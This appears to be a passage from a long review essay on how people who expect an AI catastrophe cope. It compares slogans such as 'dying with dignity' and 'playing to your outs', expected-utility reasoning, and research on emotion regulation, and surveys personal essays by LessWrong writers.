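Ladish was more worried that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. He had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who was less motivated because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail. He thought the effect was real but didn't know how large it was.

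Another commenter asked how good an out has to be before it is worth playing to. In many games the worst win is better than the best loss, so a losing player should give up anything for a chance. In life, a drastic action that improves humanity's odds by 2% might justify a great deal of suffering, while one that improves them by 0.02% might not. Someone who thinks only about winning would take either if it were the best out available. The commenter added that when every plan has only a tiny chance, the plans with the best chance may still be drastic ones, even if most drastic plans are bad. The essay doesn't answer this, and the slogan needs a limit on what people may sacrifice for an out.

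Later that year, a LessWrong writer argued that pessimists have a special reason for caution. They must hope that their picture of the situation is wrong. If it is, other people's work may be going better than they think, and a desperate gamble could ruin it.

### A hundred people with different outs

A Magic player controls their whole side of the game. But the reader who left the longest critical comment expected that a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would do "a bunch of random stuff", often at cross-purposes.

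Whether this is bad depends on how much the plans can damage each other. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if none of the hundred people acts, and each person has a plan with a 0.1% chance of saving the world on its own. If the plans are independent and harmless, carrying out all of them raises the chance of survival to 18.6%, so it helps that everyone is trying something different. But if each plan also has a 1% chance of ruining every route to survival, perhaps by setting off a conflict, carrying out all hundred lowers the chance to about 6.8%. One plan alone lowers it only from 10% to 9.99%, so its author would probably never notice the harm.

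In reply to this commenter, Ladish again pointed to the shortage of good plans but didn't suggest a way to coordinate them. "Dignity" doesn't coordinate people either, but someone who follows it is less likely to think a desperate position calls for a bold move. One commenter summed up the cautious approach as "Don't get too clever", and recommended promoting alignment research, persuading friends and volunteering on existing projects.

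The person who wrote the long comment also suspected that readers liked Ladish's slogan because it was less depressing than Yudkowsky's, not because it pointed them in a useful direction. Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for him, somewhat confident that "playing to your outs" helped people like him, and not very confident that it should replace Yudkowsky's phrase for everyone. Other readers suggested "die with honor" and "die fighting with dignity".

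### AI_WAIFU's objection

The best-known protest against dignity was a comment under Yudkowsky's own post by the user AI_WAIFU, which began "Fuck. That. Noise." AI_WAIFU argued that, whatever the odds and whatever the best course of action, aiming to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". They didn't expect to fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future, and suspected the same was true of others. If humanity did survive, they also didn't want to look back on having settled for dignity. The comment ends with a plan to think carefully about the next move, put on some anime soundtracks and get to work.

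AI_WAIFU was making a claim about motivation and did not dispute Yudkowsky's forecast. One person replied with the story of the would-be inventor of a time machine, and added that lying to keep up morale makes no sense even in a war of ideas. That is true, but AI_WAIFU hadn't proposed lying.

A colleague of Yudkowsky's liked both the post and the protest. He thought that dignity helps people stay realistic and AI_WAIFU's attitude helps them stay motivated, but that either can go wrong. He advised trying different attitudes and keeping whichever works.

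The two slogans can also suit different times. A commenter on Ladish's essay said that a period of mourning and acceptance in 2017 had been important, but didn't want that atmosphere during daily tasks. Another commenter preferred to face the likelihood of death early, while advanced AI was still easy to ignore. A lucky break would probably come late, when it would help if the key people were not panicking for the first time. These accounts are plausible, but they rest on what a few people reported or guessed about themselves.

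### Doing without a slogan

*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, a short LessWrong post based on a thought from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argues from expected utility (EU) and uses neither dignity nor outs. It argues that even if humanity is probably doomed, the future at stake is so large that trying hard to save it is worth about as much, in expectation, as saving a planetary civilisation. The post compares worrying about a fixed amount of doom to worrying about sunk costs, meaning money already spent that no decision can recover. It advises people who get bad news to feel it, then go back to choosing the action with the highest expected utility.

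For example, suppose a researcher's career would raise humanity's chance of survival from 2% to 2.0001%. That is an increase of one in a million, or 8,300 lives in expectation. The remaining risk of almost 98% is there whether or not the researcher does the work, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

The obvious complaint is that the researcher will almost certainly save nobody. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian defend such long shots in *Expected Utility Maximization*, using the example of a choice between saving one person for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. They don't rely on the usual argument that good bets pay off in the long run, because nobody gets to choose a career thousands of times.

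They ask readers to imagine that the 1,000 are stranded on an island and that someone will draw one of 100 numbered balls from an urn. At first, everyone is saved if ball 1 is drawn. The rule then changes so that each ball saves a different ten people. Each person still has a 1% chance, so nobody has a reason to object to the change. But ten people are now certain to survive, which is clearly better than one. If the two rules are equally good, the original gamble was also better than saving one person for certain.

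Someone can resist this by denying that the two are equally good. They might think, for instance, that everyone dying together is worse than the same number dying in expectation. But that belief makes a small reduction in extinction risk even more valuable.

A second argument breaks the long shot into moderate bets. Most people would prefer a 50% chance of saving five people to saving one for certain, and a 50% chance of saving 15 to saving five for certain. Taking both bets in turn gives a 25% chance of saving 15, so anyone who accepts each step should prefer that to saving one person for certain. With more steps, the odds get longer and the rewards larger, until the person will probably save nobody even though each bet looked reasonable.

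### When the slogans lead to different choices

If Ladish is right that his strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's, people who follow either slogan should choose the same projects. About a year after his essay, a LessWrong post suggested that they might not. Its author described playing to your outs as acting as if alignment were easy, since everyone is doomed if it isn't. The author objected that this gives up on the worlds where alignment is hard. They argued that people should instead multiply the probability of each case, hard and easy, by what they could achieve in it, and compare the results. The author thought the hard case was likely enough, and their own plan for it workable enough, to keep working on it. One of Ladish's earlier critics replied that this use of the phrase was exactly what they had worried about.

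Some commenters answered that alignment really was starting to look easy. This is a different argument, since a person who works on the easy case because the evidence favours it isn't relying on a convenient assumption.

A made-up example shows when the choice of slogan matters. Suppose that without further work, humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival if alignment is hard and a 40% chance if it is easy. Plan A raises only the chance in the hard world, to 0.4%. Plan B raises only the chance in the easy world, to 44%. The table compares the plans for a 5% and a 10% chance that alignment is easy.

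| Chance that alignment is easy | Plan | Added chance of survival, in percentage points | Bits gained, averaged over the two worlds | Bits gained on the overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A | 0.285 | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| 5% | B | 0.200 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 10% | A | 0.270 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| 10% | B | 0.400 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Plan A saves more lives in expectation if the easy world has a 5% chance, and plan B does if it has a 10% chance. They are equal at about 7%. Bits calculated from the overall chance of survival again rank the plans correctly. Averaging the bits from each world ranks A higher in both cases, and would do so until the easy world was about 89% likely. This is because A quadruples the odds of survival in the hard world, which counts as two bits even though hardly anyone survives there under either plan.

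Each slogan can therefore lead to a different mistake. A researcher who hears "play to your outs" as "assume you are in a world you can win" will choose B both times. At a 5% chance of the easy world, plan A adds more to humanity's chance of survival. The easy world looks like the obvious out because it holds about 95% of that chance, but most of it exists without plan B. A researcher who hears "dignity" as "do good work in the world you think is real" will choose A both times. At a 10% chance of the easy world, this lowers the chance of survival by 0.13 percentage points, or nearly 11 million lives in expectation. Ladish is right that the strategies are identical if both researchers are trying to raise the overall chance of survival, but the slogans make it easy to aim at something else.

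A commenter on Yudkowsky's post defends chasing bits by comparing it to gambling with a limited bankroll. A gambler who expects many more bets should grow the bankroll by a fraction each time and avoid risking all of it, because later gains multiply earlier ones. Early progress on alignment might work the same way. If later research multiplied the odds in the hard world by 32, humanity's chance there would rise from 0.1% to 3.1% without plan A, but from 0.4% to 11.4% with it. Plan A would then be far better than B even if the easy world had a 10% chance.

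This is a good reason to value progress that others can build on. But if people expect the later research, plan A actually raises survival in the hard world from 3.1% to 11.4%, and they should have used those figures from the start. Plain probability then gives the right answer too, so bits are useful here mainly as a reminder to count research that may come later.

The choice between A and B changes when the chance of the easy world moves from 5% to 10%, even if attitudes stay the same. Nobody in the field can measure a difference that small. Karnofsky favours a broad range of ordinary improvements because he thinks luck could be enough. He wrote in *Success without dignity* that he wasn't emotionally attached to this view, and that he expected to enjoy his work at least as much if he assumed that only a miracle could help. He chose his priorities based on what he thought was likely to happen,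 so a different slogan would have given him no reason to change them.

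## Can mood be separated from the odds?

Karnofsky expected to enjoy his work about as much under a bleak forecast as under a hopeful one. Nate Soares had argued in 2015 that moods ought to work this way, in "Detach the grim-o-meter", an essay from "Replacing Guilt", his series on finding motivation that doesn't depend on guilt. The essay belongs to a part of the series called "The dark world", where other posts urge readers to face how bad things are and draw cold resolve from it. Soares worried that those posts made him sound like a brooding character who goes around with his jaw set all day, and he wanted to correct that impression.

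### A gauge with twelve settings

Soares thought many people feel a duty to keep their gauge of grimness in line with the state of the world. They get a little grimmer when they hear about an earthquake, and may feel guilty if the grimness wears off too soon. He blamed stories for the habit. In a film, a detective looking for a kidnapped child gets grimmer as the danger grows, and relaxes only when the child is safe. A gauge like this can track the danger to one child over a few days. But Soares guessed that a person's gauge has about seven settings, or twelve on a good day, which is too few to track the state of a world with billions of people.

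If a gauge with twelve equal steps had to cover everything from no deaths to the deaths of all 8.3 billion people, each step would stand for about 690 million deaths, and no earthquake in history would move it. If each step instead multiplied the number of deaths by nearly seven, a single death would register, but anyone who expected extinction would stay near the top for life. Soares also considered scaling the gauge to the range of world events in one lifetime. A person's mood would then swing with events such as a fall in Chinese demand, which have little to do with their day.

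His solution was for people to adjust how grim they feel to the task at hand, since grimness helps them buckle down. They should get grimmer when the work gets harder and less grim when they have a chance to rest. He saw nothing wrong with looking at the bad things in the world, feeling resolve, and then having a pleasant picnic.

The opposite advice is to feel whatever fits the facts. Wennerberg assumed this when he wrote that he would be out of his mind if extinction were that likely. Someone who felt nothing on hearing that their family would probably die might well not have taken it in. But the advice doesn't cover how long the feeling should last, and a researcher may live with the same forecast for ten years.

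### How closely does dread follow probability?

Dread often doesn't rise and fall with the odds. If it did, detaching mood from them would be very hard. In *Risk as feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues drew on clinical and physiological research to argue that people's emotional reactions to a risk often diverge from their own assessment of it, and that when this happens, emotion tends to drive what they do. They distinguished the dread a person feels now from the emotions that person expects to feel later. A researcher who lies awake over a forecast feels dread now, while one who keeps working because they would be ashamed to have given up is acting on an expected emotion, which Soares's advice doesn't target.

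Fear can also make people neglect probability. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue that people who face a fearsome risk often exaggerate the benefits of measures against it. This may partly explain the appeal of the rash schemes that worried Ladish's commenters. But Sunstein and Zeckhauser were mostly concerned with very unlikely disasters, and strong fear of a 20% risk of extinction isn't obviously an overreaction.

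If dread depends much more on the outcome than on its likelihood, a more hopeful forecast may bring little relief. A researcher who talks themselves down from a p(doom) of 60% to 30% may feel nearly as bad as before. That is another reason not to adopt a hopeful belief to improve one's mood. It also means that someone at 15% may need as much help with fear as someone at 90%. Neither work studied people who had lived for years with a belief about human extinction, so this is an extrapolation.

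### Detaching on command

One LessWrong reader took Soares's essay to imply that people can separate their mood from the odds as soon as they notice that they have linked the two. The reader was having trouble doing this and asked the forum for advice.

One answer treated the problem like procrastination. It advised deciding in advance what to do with free time and starting at once, without first setting aside time to feel sad. A to-do list on the wall by the desk might help, and so might meditation, which can convince people that they have some control over their attention. The answer also advised checking for a hidden belief that feeling bad about a problem helps to solve it, and suggested that people may feel bad partly for status, because distress shows others that they care.

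Another person thought the real answer was to start trying to improve the state of the world and take some consolation in doing one's best. This is good advice for a worried bystander, but it helps less when someone already works on AI risk and hears the bad news through that work.

### Yudkowsky's three methods

Yudkowsky gave a more personal answer ten years after Soares, in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*. He wrote it in December 2025 at the request of Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong member who had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about the risk. Yudkowsky predicted it would help hardly anyone.

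Yudkowsky's first method is to refuse to be the character whom the end of the world drives mad. He writes fiction, and he considers that character a cliché he would not want to write or be. He began refusing such roles at about nine, when he decided not to turn into Raistlin Majere, a brilliant, sickly wizard in a series of fantasy novels who becomes evil. He asks whether dramatic behaviour would help an intelligent protagonist or only a hack author. Like Soares, who made the same point with his detective, he thinks people learn from stories how they are supposed to break down.

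Yudkowsky's second method is to remember that the end of the world is not about him. He recalls someone who thought they were about to build artificial general intelligence, met him, and then agonised over having almost destroyed the world. In his view, this person was still making the story about themselves, just in a new way. He sides with President Truman against J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb and came to Truman with his remorse. One reader wondered whether Truman was just making the bomb about himself. Yudkowsky does allow people to examine their mistakes. He spent his teenage years trying to speed up the arrival of self-improving AI, and later worked out what he had done wrong and changed his approach without making a show of regret.

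The third method is to decide to stay sane. Yudkowsky thinks part of the mind holds images that feel like predictions of one's own behaviour but work as plans. On rare occasions he uses such an image to get out of bed, picturing himself getting up in a few seconds and letting the picture turn into movement. For the same reason, he refuses to picture himself doing something stupid or dramatic when the news gets worse. He warns that people who keep telling themselves a breakdown would be only natural may end up acting one out.

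He insists that this isn't the convenient self-deception he attacked in 2022, though it can look like it. A person who gets up on time one morning in three can know that and still picture getting up now, because the picture is a plan rather than a belief. He doesn't claim that the trick removes suffering. Touching a hot stove hurts whatever a person expects, and he thinks some other suffering may not depend on expectations either. If the trouble is a shortage of a neurotransmitter, he expects medication to work better than clear thinking.

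Some readers disagreed that the methods were unteachable. One had used all three for a long time, and another found the instructions clear enough to follow. A third tried the trick for getting out of bed and couldn't do it as described, but still got up. People who succeed are probably more likely to comment, so these reports don't show how many others could use the methods.

The essay did little for a reader who had no plans to go insane but was anxious about everyone dying. This reader had been sleeping badly while reading *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, before bed. After their girlfriend suggested a connection, they stopped reading it at bedtime and slept fine again, without changing their forecast or learning any mental technique. A doctoral student in clinical psychology recommended self-compassion exercises to the same reader, because these don't depend on the worry being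 exaggerated or the circumstances improving.

Yudkowsky regards how to avoid feeling terrible as a very different question, and doesn't consider himself much of an expert on it. He mentioned that becoming less reluctant to spend money had helped him. So had starting a romantic relationship on the assumption that everyone might soon be dead, so he should have more fun and worry less about preserving it. He thought this had made the relationship much stronger. His three methods are therefore mainly about conduct, whereas Soares also wanted people to feel better.

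### What should a sane person do?

Kaj Sotala, who also writes on LessWrong, objected that staying sane requires knowing what to do as well as what not to do. He argued that someone who finds meaning in leaving a mark on a lasting world may have no idea how to respond sanely when that world ends. Yudkowsky replied, "Base plan: Stay still, die quietly." He said this was already better than going crazy, and that anyone who thinks of a better plan can switch to it.

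That works as advice to someone about to do something destructive, but the problem for the person Sotala imagines is lying still. Another commenter added that sanity requires much more than avoiding drama, because people can also fail quietly, for instance by using contempt to push away information they need.

The essay's premise bothered a different group of readers. One of them wanted to help persuade the public but was nowhere near 99% sure of doom, and felt that the essay asked them to treat the end of the world as settled. They wrote that a fixed 99% "doesn't call me to action; it calls me to make peace." Someone replied that the essay was mostly for people who already think the world is likely to end. That describes its audience fairly, but its methods don't depend on that premise. A frightened person who puts the chance of doom at 15% can refuse to play the tortured soul just as well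 as Yudkowsky can.

### What experiments show about controlling emotion

Psychologists have tested similar but more ordinary methods. *Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) combines 306 experimental comparisons of strategies for regulating emotion. Effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the strategy worked as intended. An effect of 0.36 means the average person who used a strategy did better than about 64% of those who didn't. The table shows the results next to the closest advice from the essays and forum replies. The matches are loose because nobody designed the experiments to test this advice.

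| Strategy | Effect | Closest advice |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a different perspective | 0.45 | Remember that it's not about you |
| Rethinking the situation | 0.36 | Stop treating life as a story |
| Hiding signs of the emotion | 0.32 | Avoid drama |
| Distraction | 0.27 | Go on a picnic, or start on a project |
| Rethinking the emotion itself | 0.23 | Ask whether feeling bad is about status |
| Trying not to feel the emotion | −0.04 | None |
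| Trying not to think about its cause | −0.12 | None |
| Concentration | −0.26 | Keep the grim-o-meter accurate |

The evidence supports the essays fairly well, since their advice resembles the strategies that work and the habit Soares criticized resembles the one that did the most harm. People who try to detach by ordering themselves not to feel afraid or not to think about AI will probably fail.

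*Emotion Regulation*, a textbook chapter, groups the same results by what the experimenters measured. Rethinking a situation had an effect of 0.45 on how people said they felt, but did not significantly affect physiological measures. Strategies aimed at the outward response, such as hiding an emotion, had a large effect of 0.90 on behaviour but did not significantly affect feelings. Acting calm is therefore much easier than feeling calm. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that people can decide how to behave as the news gets worse, and suggests that Soares's goal is harder to reach.

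The effect sizes are in dispute. Hemenover and Augustine (2009), in *On the relative effectiveness of affect regulation strategies*, found larger effects, 0.65 for rethinking and 0.46 for distraction. They later questioned whether the 2012 figures were accurate and whether they apply outside the laboratory. Miles, Sheeran and Webb, in *Meta-analytic estimates predict the effectiveness of emotion regulation strategies*, replied that the criticism came from misunderstandings and disagreements over method. Both teams found that the two strategies help.

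People can know a good strategy and still not use it. *Effective regulation of affect* (Webb, Schweiger Gallo and colleagues, 2012) describes three ways the attempt can fail: people may not notice that they need to calm down, may not settle on whether or how to do it, or may not carry out the strategy they chose. The review presents evidence that if-then plans can help. For example, a researcher might decide, "If I catch myself rereading forecasts after ten at night, I'll close the laptop and phone a friend." LessWrong users call these trigger-action plans, and a commenter thought they were a variant of Yudkowsky's third method. That method, the least teachable of his three, may therefore have a version that most people can practise.

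Detachment looks like a skill people can learn, but its effect is moderate. An effect of a third or a half of a standard deviation weakens a feeling but leaves much of it in place, so the reader who couldn't detach on command was not unusually bad at it. Researchers who practise every day might do better than volunteers following an experimenter's instructions, or they might do worse because they keep getting bad news.

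### Does calm weaken the will to act?

Soares assumed that people could lighten their mood and keep their resolve. Brett Ford and colleagues tested a similar idea on American politics in *The Political is Personal* (2023), using two diary studies and two experiments. About 200 people completed daily surveys for two weeks in the winter of 2017–18 for the first diary study, and about 800 did so for three weeks in late 2019, during the impeachment investigation of President Trump, for the second. Participants described a political event they had been thinking about and rated how it made them feel, how well they had managed those feelings and how motivated they were to take political action.

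The larger diary study used scales from 0 to 6. On days when people were one point more successful than usual at reappraisal, which means rethinking an event so that it upsets them less, their psychological well-being was 0.04 points higher and their motivation to act was 0.02 points lower. For distraction, motivation was 0.03 points lower. These effects are tiny, but average motivation was only 0.51. If the relationship is linear, motivation would be 0.12 points lower on a day of complete success at reappraisal than on a day of no success, a difference of nearly a quarter of that average. People who were generally better at reappraisal were not significantly less motivated than others.

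In the first experiment, with 922 people, exposure to everyday politics raised anger, worry, disgust, sadness and outrage. People who felt these emotions more strongly were more motivated to act, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.43. The second experiment assigned 1,277 people to reappraisal, distraction, acceptance or no strategy before they watched a political video. Distraction lowered each emotion by at least 0.4 standard deviations and reappraisal by at least 0.24, assuming the groups were equal in size. The researchers estimated that reappraisal, by lowering worry, raised psychological well-being by 0.14 points and cut motivation to act by 0.17.

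That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment randomised what people did about their feelings but not how worried they were. Worried people may already have cared more about politics.

Acceptance, meaning not fighting one's feelings, had mixed results. In the larger diary study, it was associated with slightly better well-being and no loss of motivation. In the experiment, it reduced every emotion except worry, which is probably the most important one for people who expect an AI catastrophe. The reduction in the other emotions was again mostly associated with less motivation to act. This Election's *Politics and Emotional Regulation*, a podcast interview with Ford, reports newer research suggesting that acceptance and positive emotions may let people feel better and stay engaged.

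Some of the things people tell themselves to calm down may weaken their urge to act more than others. In HealthDay's *Keeping close track of political news exacts an emotional and physical toll*, Ford's co-author Matthew Feinberg gave the example of people reminding themselves that politics has little to do with their personal lives. That thought is soothing because it makes the stakes seem lower, so it probably also weakens the urge to act. Soares wanted readers to keep the stakes in full view and give up only the permanent grimness, which might weaken that urge less.

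Ford called the trade-off an "unfortunate dilemma" in the University of Toronto's *Researchers find a daily dose of politics leads to stress*. In *Too upset to stay engaged?*, also from the university, she suggested that people might use reappraisal to get through the day while staying in touch with their negative emotions for motivation. She mentioned the students from Parkland, Florida, who said after the shooting at their school that they wanted to stay angry so they would keep pushing for gun control, but she warned that staying angry is a heavy burden. Her compromise is close to that of Soares, who wanted people to get grim when the work called for it.

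AI researchers probably lose little drive on an ordinary working day, when a salary and colleagues keep them going whether or not they are afraid. The loss could matter more for decisions that take unusual resolve, such as resigning in public as Coxon did.

People who calm themselves down may also become complacent about the facts. PsyPost's *Why voters reject opposing facts* describes studies by a researcher named Kiil that are partly reassuring. In the second study, a more accepting frame of mind did not change whether people believed unwelcome political facts, and a habit of reappraisal was unrelated to how they judged political statements. In the third, acceptance again made no difference to the gap between how people judged welcome and unwelcome facts, but the results for reappraisal were different. The studies are therefore more reassuring about acceptance than about reappraisal. Party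 loyalty may stabilize political beliefs in a way that nothing does for a p(doom), so a person's estimate could still drift as they relax. Researchers can check for this by writing down their estimate and their reasons for it, then asking what new evidence has changed it.

Detachment may also make people easier to work with. SPARQtools, which summarises psychological research, describes an experiment by Eran Halperin and colleagues in which 161 Israeli students read an article about the country's Arab minority that was likely to upset them. Among right-wing students, those told to read it in a detached way felt less negative emotion and were more politically tolerant than those told to experience their feelings fully. If the same holds for people who disagree about AI, calm would help preserve the trust that Ladish's commenters feared desperate people would use up.

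## How do people say they live with expecting catastrophe?

Several people who expect an AI catastrophe have written personal essays about how they live with that expectation. Each writer reports what seemed to help them, and sometimes what seemed to help a few people they have advised. Nobody compared these people with others who tried something else, so the essays can't show that a method works. They describe the methods in some detail, and some of the comments under them are from readers for whom the advice failed.

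### Judge yourself by your effort

In February 2023 Duncan Sabien and Gretta Duleba published companion essays on how to be okay, which they helped each other write. Sabien's "A Way to Be Okay" draws on a theory that people feel all right only while they have a plan they expect to succeed. Someone whose plan requires another thirty years of life stops feeling all right when they no longer expect to live that long. They may become depressed, search frantically for a new plan, or stop looking at the evidence.

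Sabien advises people to adopt a plan that outside events can't spoil. They should see themselves as people who do the best they can with what they have, and count it as a victory if they did so throughout. He gives similar advice to middle-school students waiting for a parent to admit being unfair. The parent may never admit it, so the student should find another way to feel settled. Sabien thinks it frighteningly likely that he will die before his child turns twelve. He accepts that this would be a tragedy, but says it can't take away the fact that he tried.

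This is a more forgiving standard than Yudkowsky's dignity, which counts only what improves humanity's odds. A researcher who spends five careful years on an idea that turns out to be worthless earns no dignity in Yudkowsky's sense, but still succeeds by Sabien's standard. The risk is that anxious people will always think they could have done more. Sabien replies that "giving more" was often never a real option, so they didn't fail by giving less. He adds that many people need the opposite lesson because they blame everything on circumstances. His essay therefore suits conscientious readers who feel responsible for things they can't control.

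Sabien's spouse, Logan Strohl, wrote that the essay, at least on a first reading, seemed "pretty self deceptive". Strohl was thinking of the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's story about a man in love with a princess he can never marry. The man could decide that his love was foolish and that a rich brewer's widow would do just as well. Similarly, someone who can't save the world might decide that they only ever wanted to try. Sabien disliked that outcome as much as Strohl did. He eventually wrote that he had been wrong, and that people should be ready to become what Kierkegaard called a knight of infinite resignation, who gives up on marrying the princess but still loves her. With this amendment, a researcher still wants humanity to survive, and uses effort only as a measure of their own conduct.

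In "Being at peace with doom" (2023), Johannes Mayer wrote that he could think about doom, with all the relevant considerations in mind, and feel no distress. He still aimed to prevent it and kept planning how, but he believed he had become calm by no longer wanting the doom to go away and no longer grasping at hope. He compared this to playing games in which the enemy always wins in the end, which people enjoy anyway. He admitted that his calm might be a fluke and that he hadn't really explained how to achieve it. He suggested using a meditation app or trying the instruction "Just give up the struggle." That may be enough for people who already meditate, but it gives others little guidance.

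Mayer also wrote that a person can work hard against doom while believing that nothing they do will make a difference. A commenter objected strongly that "You don't get dignity points for trying". In the commenter's view, people earn them only by improving the odds, and someone who sees no chance that a project will help should look for a better one. Mayer replied that he agreed about which projects to choose. He said he had picked the most extreme case because anyone who can work calmly on something futile can also work calmly on something with a small chance of success.

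The commenter is right about dignity, but that doesn't conflict with Mayer's claim, which is about mood. However, Mayer never gives a reason to make an effort that cannot succeed. His main example is a strategy game in which he ran out of resources and could build only boxes of dirt. He was sure he would lose but kept defending his base, and he won after his opponent grew careless. His position had never been hopeless, so the story is an argument about the odds, and a good reason to doubt one's own certainty.

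### Grieve for the future you expected

In *Another Way to Be Okay*, Duleba asks readers to separate the troubles they can control from those they can't. Nearly everything about a global catastrophe is outside their control, even for a leading AI researcher, who won't save everyone alone. People who refuse to accept this tend to become anxious, angry or despondent. Duleba, who helps people with relationship and sexual problems for a living, thinks they need to grieve and can do so deliberately.

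Duleba, a mother of three, says she pictures the future she used to expect and what she loved about it, then reminds herself that it was only ever a prediction. Next she pictures the world she now believes in and lists the differences, a few of which may be a relief. Rage, fear and despair build and then subside. At their peak she wonders whether she can stand them, and so far she always has. Afterwards she stretches, drinks water, rests and gets on with her life. A big change in expectations takes many rounds of this. She can "barely breathe" when she thinks of her children's lives being cut short, and says she hasn't completely solved the problem for herself.

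Ruben Bloom, who helps run LessWrong, gives similar advice in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025). He thinks people can tolerate almost any emotion, and that fighting a painful one makes it worse. He lets sadness about the world stay while he eats a good meal or plays with his baby daughter, and finds that it often fades into the background once he stops resisting. He thinks people should change a feeling only by making their beliefs more accurate or by changing the world, not by believing something false or filling their attention with distractions. This is stricter than the advice of Soares, who recommended a picnic, though Bloom does allow people to remember good things alongside the bad.

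A commenter on Duleba's essay called grief "an avoidable problem" and described acceptance as a single move: "you say all's well and you move on". The commenter conceded that this takes a lot of preparation, and that people must not become so accepting that they never act. In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), which reviews the other essays, Bloom instead says he isn't sure he wants to be at peace. He wants to be at peace with his feelings, but he thinks the world is in a bad way and that it is fitting to feel bad about it.

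A parent who commented on Mayer's essay preferred to be angry at those who impose the risk. The commenter found this anger healthy and motivating, and thought the public discounts warnings delivered without outrage. Wennerberg's reaction to the calm researchers at AI labs suggests this is sometimes true. Mayer replied that he tends to distrust people who argue angrily, and worried about recruiting crowds who are outraged but can't explain why. Both may be right, since audiences may respond differently to anger.

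### Look at the danger, or look away

Bloom believes most people spend far too little time looking at the danger, and he calls himself a "Looker" to signal that he would rather look too much. In his view, someone who believes in doom but never thinks about it is hardly better off than someone who doesn't believe in it. He suspects that looking will hurt him a bit but may be good for the planet.

A writer named Sarah chose differently in *a defence of slowness at the end of the world*. She describes living in two worlds, a fast one with only a few years left and a slow one with all the time she wants. She can stand the fast world for minutes or hours before her mind returns to the slow one. She thinks people should work in the fast world but live in the slow one, with coffee in bed on Sundays and television series they have already seen. She admits this is a form of denial. Bloom doesn't object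 to putting the fear aside for a while, but he thinks trying to avoid it altogether is a mistake.

One of the more worried replies to the slow guide compared Bloom's habit of returning to the subject of doom to obsessive-compulsive disorder. The commenter thought people could develop mental rituals for keeping their belief in doom high, as if it would be immoral to relax. The standard treatment for the disorder exposes patients to a feared thought while they refrain from the ritual they use to relieve it. The commenter suggested spending one to five minutes in private making the best case that p(doom) is close to zero, because believing it for a few minutes would do no harm and might loosen the fixation. Bloom's guide recommends the same kind of therapy for people who can think of nothing but doom, but he would expose them to the painful thoughts instead of the hopeful ones.

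People who advise facing the danger have found that they can bear it, but some readers want only to look away. One man who respected Duleba's essay wrote that he was "still not okay" and craved ignorance. He envied his wife, who as far as he knew had never heard of these beliefs. He planned to leave LessWrong and advised others to do the same unless they were going to solve alignment. Duleba told him to do what he needed to do, and hoped he could find someone to talk to who already knew about the danger and was further along in accepting it.

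### Decide what to do with the day

Bloom wrote his earlier guide, *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022), for people who had just become frightened. Within the same two weeks, Yudkowsky had announced "death with dignity" and AI labs had published impressive results. Bloom told readers to work out their own forecast, find their own way of living with it and give themselves weeks or months to adjust. He advised them not to act rashly and said they might have to be patient before they could contribute anything. He also warned them about the unilateralist's curse: when many people separately consider a drastic step, the one who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to take it. If a plan looks obvious and nobody has tried it, others have probably seen a problem with it.

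*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a 2023 list of such writing, recommended starting with this guide. But the advice to work out one's own forecast was hard for outsiders to follow. One reader had studied the arguments for years and still couldn't judge them. He had the impression that most LessWrong commenters thought he was going to die and should borrow money for a degree in machine learning. Bloom replied that he should be quite convinced before taking out loans, and that what a forum's commenters seemed to think wasn't enough. Others told him he didn't need the degree and could apply for a grant. Another reader didn't trust their own alarm because they suspected the right blogs could alarm them just as much about hyperinflation or animal suffering.

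Once the shock has passed, the writers differ over whether a person should work on AI risk at all. Duleba gives readers permission to do something else. Her own work does nothing about AI, but she hopes it makes the world slightly more worth saving. Bloom doesn't think a good person would retire to the countryside while a miracle is still possible. But like Yudkowsky, he thinks people should work less hard and spend more time on hobbies and family when their efforts barely change the chance of survival. Bloom's slow guide is for people who already believe the worst and want to keep working, while Duleba's advice also suits those who have no way to help, or who have tried and want to stop.

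### Turning 20

Parv Mahajan's *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse* (2025) gives less advice than the other essays and describes more of the experience. Mahajan, a university student, had watched Anthropic's Claude go from not understanding his homework to solving it easily over one semester. A chart of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans, filled him with what he calls "hype-dread". He thought "Wow, 4 hours!" and then "Oh no, 4 hours." He stopped going to lectures and worked in the research building until he couldn't form a sentence. For many months he would look at a leaf or a building and cry because he did not want the world that contained it to end.

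By the time Mahajan wrote, he cried less. He was spending hours with friends, hugging people more tightly and forgiving himself for wasted days, because "there is no time to do otherwise". He expected his effect on the risk to round down to zero, yet felt that he had to act now or never. A commenter told him to aim to reduce the risk by 0.01% or 0.0001%, since no one person could expect to achieve 1%. Mahajan thought a few researchers might manage 1%. He also rejected believing in oneself as a way to keep up morale. He wrote that he might be a faster sprinter than his neighbour, but both would lose to a 747, and he thought he could know that and still be happy.

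Mahajan had taken courage from *Mourning a life without AI*, in which Jurkovic looked at his only pair of winter boots and thought he would probably never buy another. Mahajan's own essay drew replies from people younger than he was. A 15-year-old doubted that he would have a normal time at high school, let alone at college. An 18-year-old in China had held a winter solstice ceremony for three people, including himself. Some older readers answered that they too had grown up under the threat of nuclear war, or that being 20 had always felt like this. Several worried that Mahajan would burn out. He replied that he had sounded more depressed in the essay than he meant to, that he was happy on most days, and that he had planned what to give up if he burned out.

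### "You will be OK"

One reply came from Boaz Barak, a 51-year-old Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI. He said Mahajan was extremely likely to live to see his 30s and 40s, and probably even his 110s. He then wrote a longer answer for young people on the forum, *You will be OK* (2025).

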